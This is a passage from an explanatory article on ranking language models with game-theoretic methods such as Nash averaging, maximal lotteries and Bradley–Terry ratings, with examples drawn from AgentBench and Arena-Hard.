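A third approach treats evaluation as a game in which two players each secretly choose a model, and the player whose model wins the comparison wins the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to paper, but one who randomly chooses each option a third of the time cannot be beaten on average. A mix with this property is a Nash equilibrium.

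Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues' paper, rates each model by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Maximal lotteries, an older idea from voting theory, use the winning margin instead of the log-odds and report the mix itself. By contrast, a model's average score depends on which opponents the tester included, because it treats every opponent as equally likely, as *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out.

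Suppose each option in rock-paper-scissors wins 99% of the time against the option it beats. With three options, every average score is 50% and every rating is the same. The table shows the effect of adding a second, identical scissors.

| Option | Average score | Bradley–Terry rating | Equilibrium share | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 66% | +90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | 34% | −90 | 1/3 | 0 |
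| Scissors | 50% | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second scissors | 50% | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Rock's Elo rating rises because it now has two opponents that it nearly always beats. Its 180-point lead over paper implies a 74% win rate against paper, but it wins only 1% of those games. The Nash averages don't change, because the equilibrium splits the original share for scissors between the two copies and leaves the shares for rock and paper the same.

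Adding a copy of a competitor distorts Bradley–Terry ratings only if the results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, but results can fail to fit even without a cycle. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings from a round robin of the three predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%.

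Near-copies are common on leaderboards, which often list several versions or settings of one model. Adding a model that is not a near-copy can also change a ranking based on average place. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on a world history test by their average place for accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama-2, the least accurate of all, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

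The maximal lottery for the four-model table at the start of this section gives 1/7 to A, 4/7 to B, 2/7 to D and nothing to C. In a three-way cycle, each model's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and B's is the largest because D beats A by the widest margin. A, B and D do equally well against the mix, so the method ranks them as tied above C, despite B's larger share. Lanctot and colleagues turn such results into a full ranking by removing the models in the mix, solving the game again for the rest, and repeating.

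### Results on language models

Lanctot and colleagues applied these methods to AgentBench, which tested 25 language models on eight tasks, including using databases and shopping online. GPT-4 was a Condorcet winner and came first under every voting rule they tried. Repeated maximal lotteries ranked six models in strict order, then placed ChatGLM and text-bison-001 together on the next level. The method also separated text-davinci-002 from text-bison-001, whose overall scores were only 0.07 apart. After the five stronger models were removed, text-davinci-002 won more tasks than it lost against each remaining model.

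Nash averaging gave a less useful result. It treats benchmark data as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the tasks. The equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks and none on the other six tasks. With these weights, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it led every task except web shopping. Balduzzi and colleagues, who proposed the method, warn that it takes an adversarial view and takes control of the weights away from the user.

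*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt and earns points when that prompt separates the models. The other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model and try to win the comparison. The rebel takes a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it from its equilibrium strategy.

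The researchers rated 17 models on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the equilibrium rankings matched Elo's except that a few models moved by one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen well below first, but both versions of the equilibrium rating still ranked it first after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging its own answers, so its first place may partly reflect self-preference, but the equilibrium ratings' resistance to copied prompts does not depend on that.

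Whether a rating should ignore repeated prompts depends on why they are repeated. If a developer floods a site with prompts that suit its model, ignoring them helps. But if many users ask for help with spreadsheets, the repetition shows what people need, and a model that is good at spreadsheets should be rated higher for it. Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to repeated tasks because it leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues reply that a site open to anyone needs protection against redundant prompts as well as redundant models. In their simulations, developers who maximised Elo kept improving the skill that the prompts already tested most.

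#### Training on circular preferences

Cycles also cause trouble in training, because developers often teach a model to maximise a single score learned from a judge's preferences, and a single score cannot represent a cycle. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to do as well as possible against its strongest nearby opponent on the criterion where it did worst. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 42.4% to 49.2% on Arena-Hard and from 37.1% to 55.4% on AlpacaEval. A simpler version, which trained only against the original model and so faced no cycles among opponents, reached 47.6% and 51.2%, so most of the improvement came from something other than handling cycles.

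### The case for staying with Bradley–Terry

The gap between two models' Bradley–Terry ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, whereas a voting rule gives only an order and a maximal lottery gives shares that are easy to misread. Bradley–Terry can also place models on the same scale when they have never been compared directly, while the three-player game requires a verdict for every pair of models on every prompt. With 17 models, 500 prompts and eight verdicts per comparison, this required 544,000 verdicts.

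Another, smaller advantage of Bradley–Terry is its standard formula for confidence intervals, though a tester can bootstrap any ranking method. Equilibrium ratings are harder to summarise with an interval because a small change in one win rate can make them jump. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost level. If C beats A 51% of the time, the three models form a cycle and each has a Nash average of zero. If A beats C 51% of the time instead, A is the only model in the equilibrium, and B's Nash average drops by the equivalent of about 260 rating points. In a Bradley–Terry fit to a round robin, the same change raises A by about 5 points, lowers C by about 5, and leaves B unchanged.

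The strongest argument for the simpler model is that the results usually contain few cycles for it to misrepresent. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models once they balanced the answer order. In Gupta and Kumar's comparison with human rankings, Bradley–Terry and Copeland did exactly as well as simple win rates, and Schulze did exactly as well as repairing the cycles.

Gordienko and colleagues give one reason why cycles may be absent. Majorities cannot be circular if the models can be placed on a line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it. Ties need a separate rule when the number of measures is even. This single-peak condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of their 3,486 combinations of models and measures. The other combinations may also be free of cycles, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

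Alternatives can still predict better when the data are uneven. In simulated contests where at least 59% of pairs had never met, soft Condorcet optimisation came closest to the true order. Elo was about as good when opponents were chosen at random but worse when they had similar skill, which is closer to how Arena pairs models. On real games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, Elo put an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players in the wrong order, compared with 8.10 for soft Condorcet optimisation. The 8.10 is the lowest error on the test games at any point in training, so it slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

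For a leaderboard of hundreds of models with many missing pairs, these gains are too small to justify giving up ratings that readers can convert into win rates. However, when a few leading models form a cycle with wide, well-measured margins, Bradley–Terry would give false predictions, a voting rule would have to contradict some of the results, and an equilibrium would rank the models as tied. For a cycle of three models, a publisher can print the three pairwise win rates instead.
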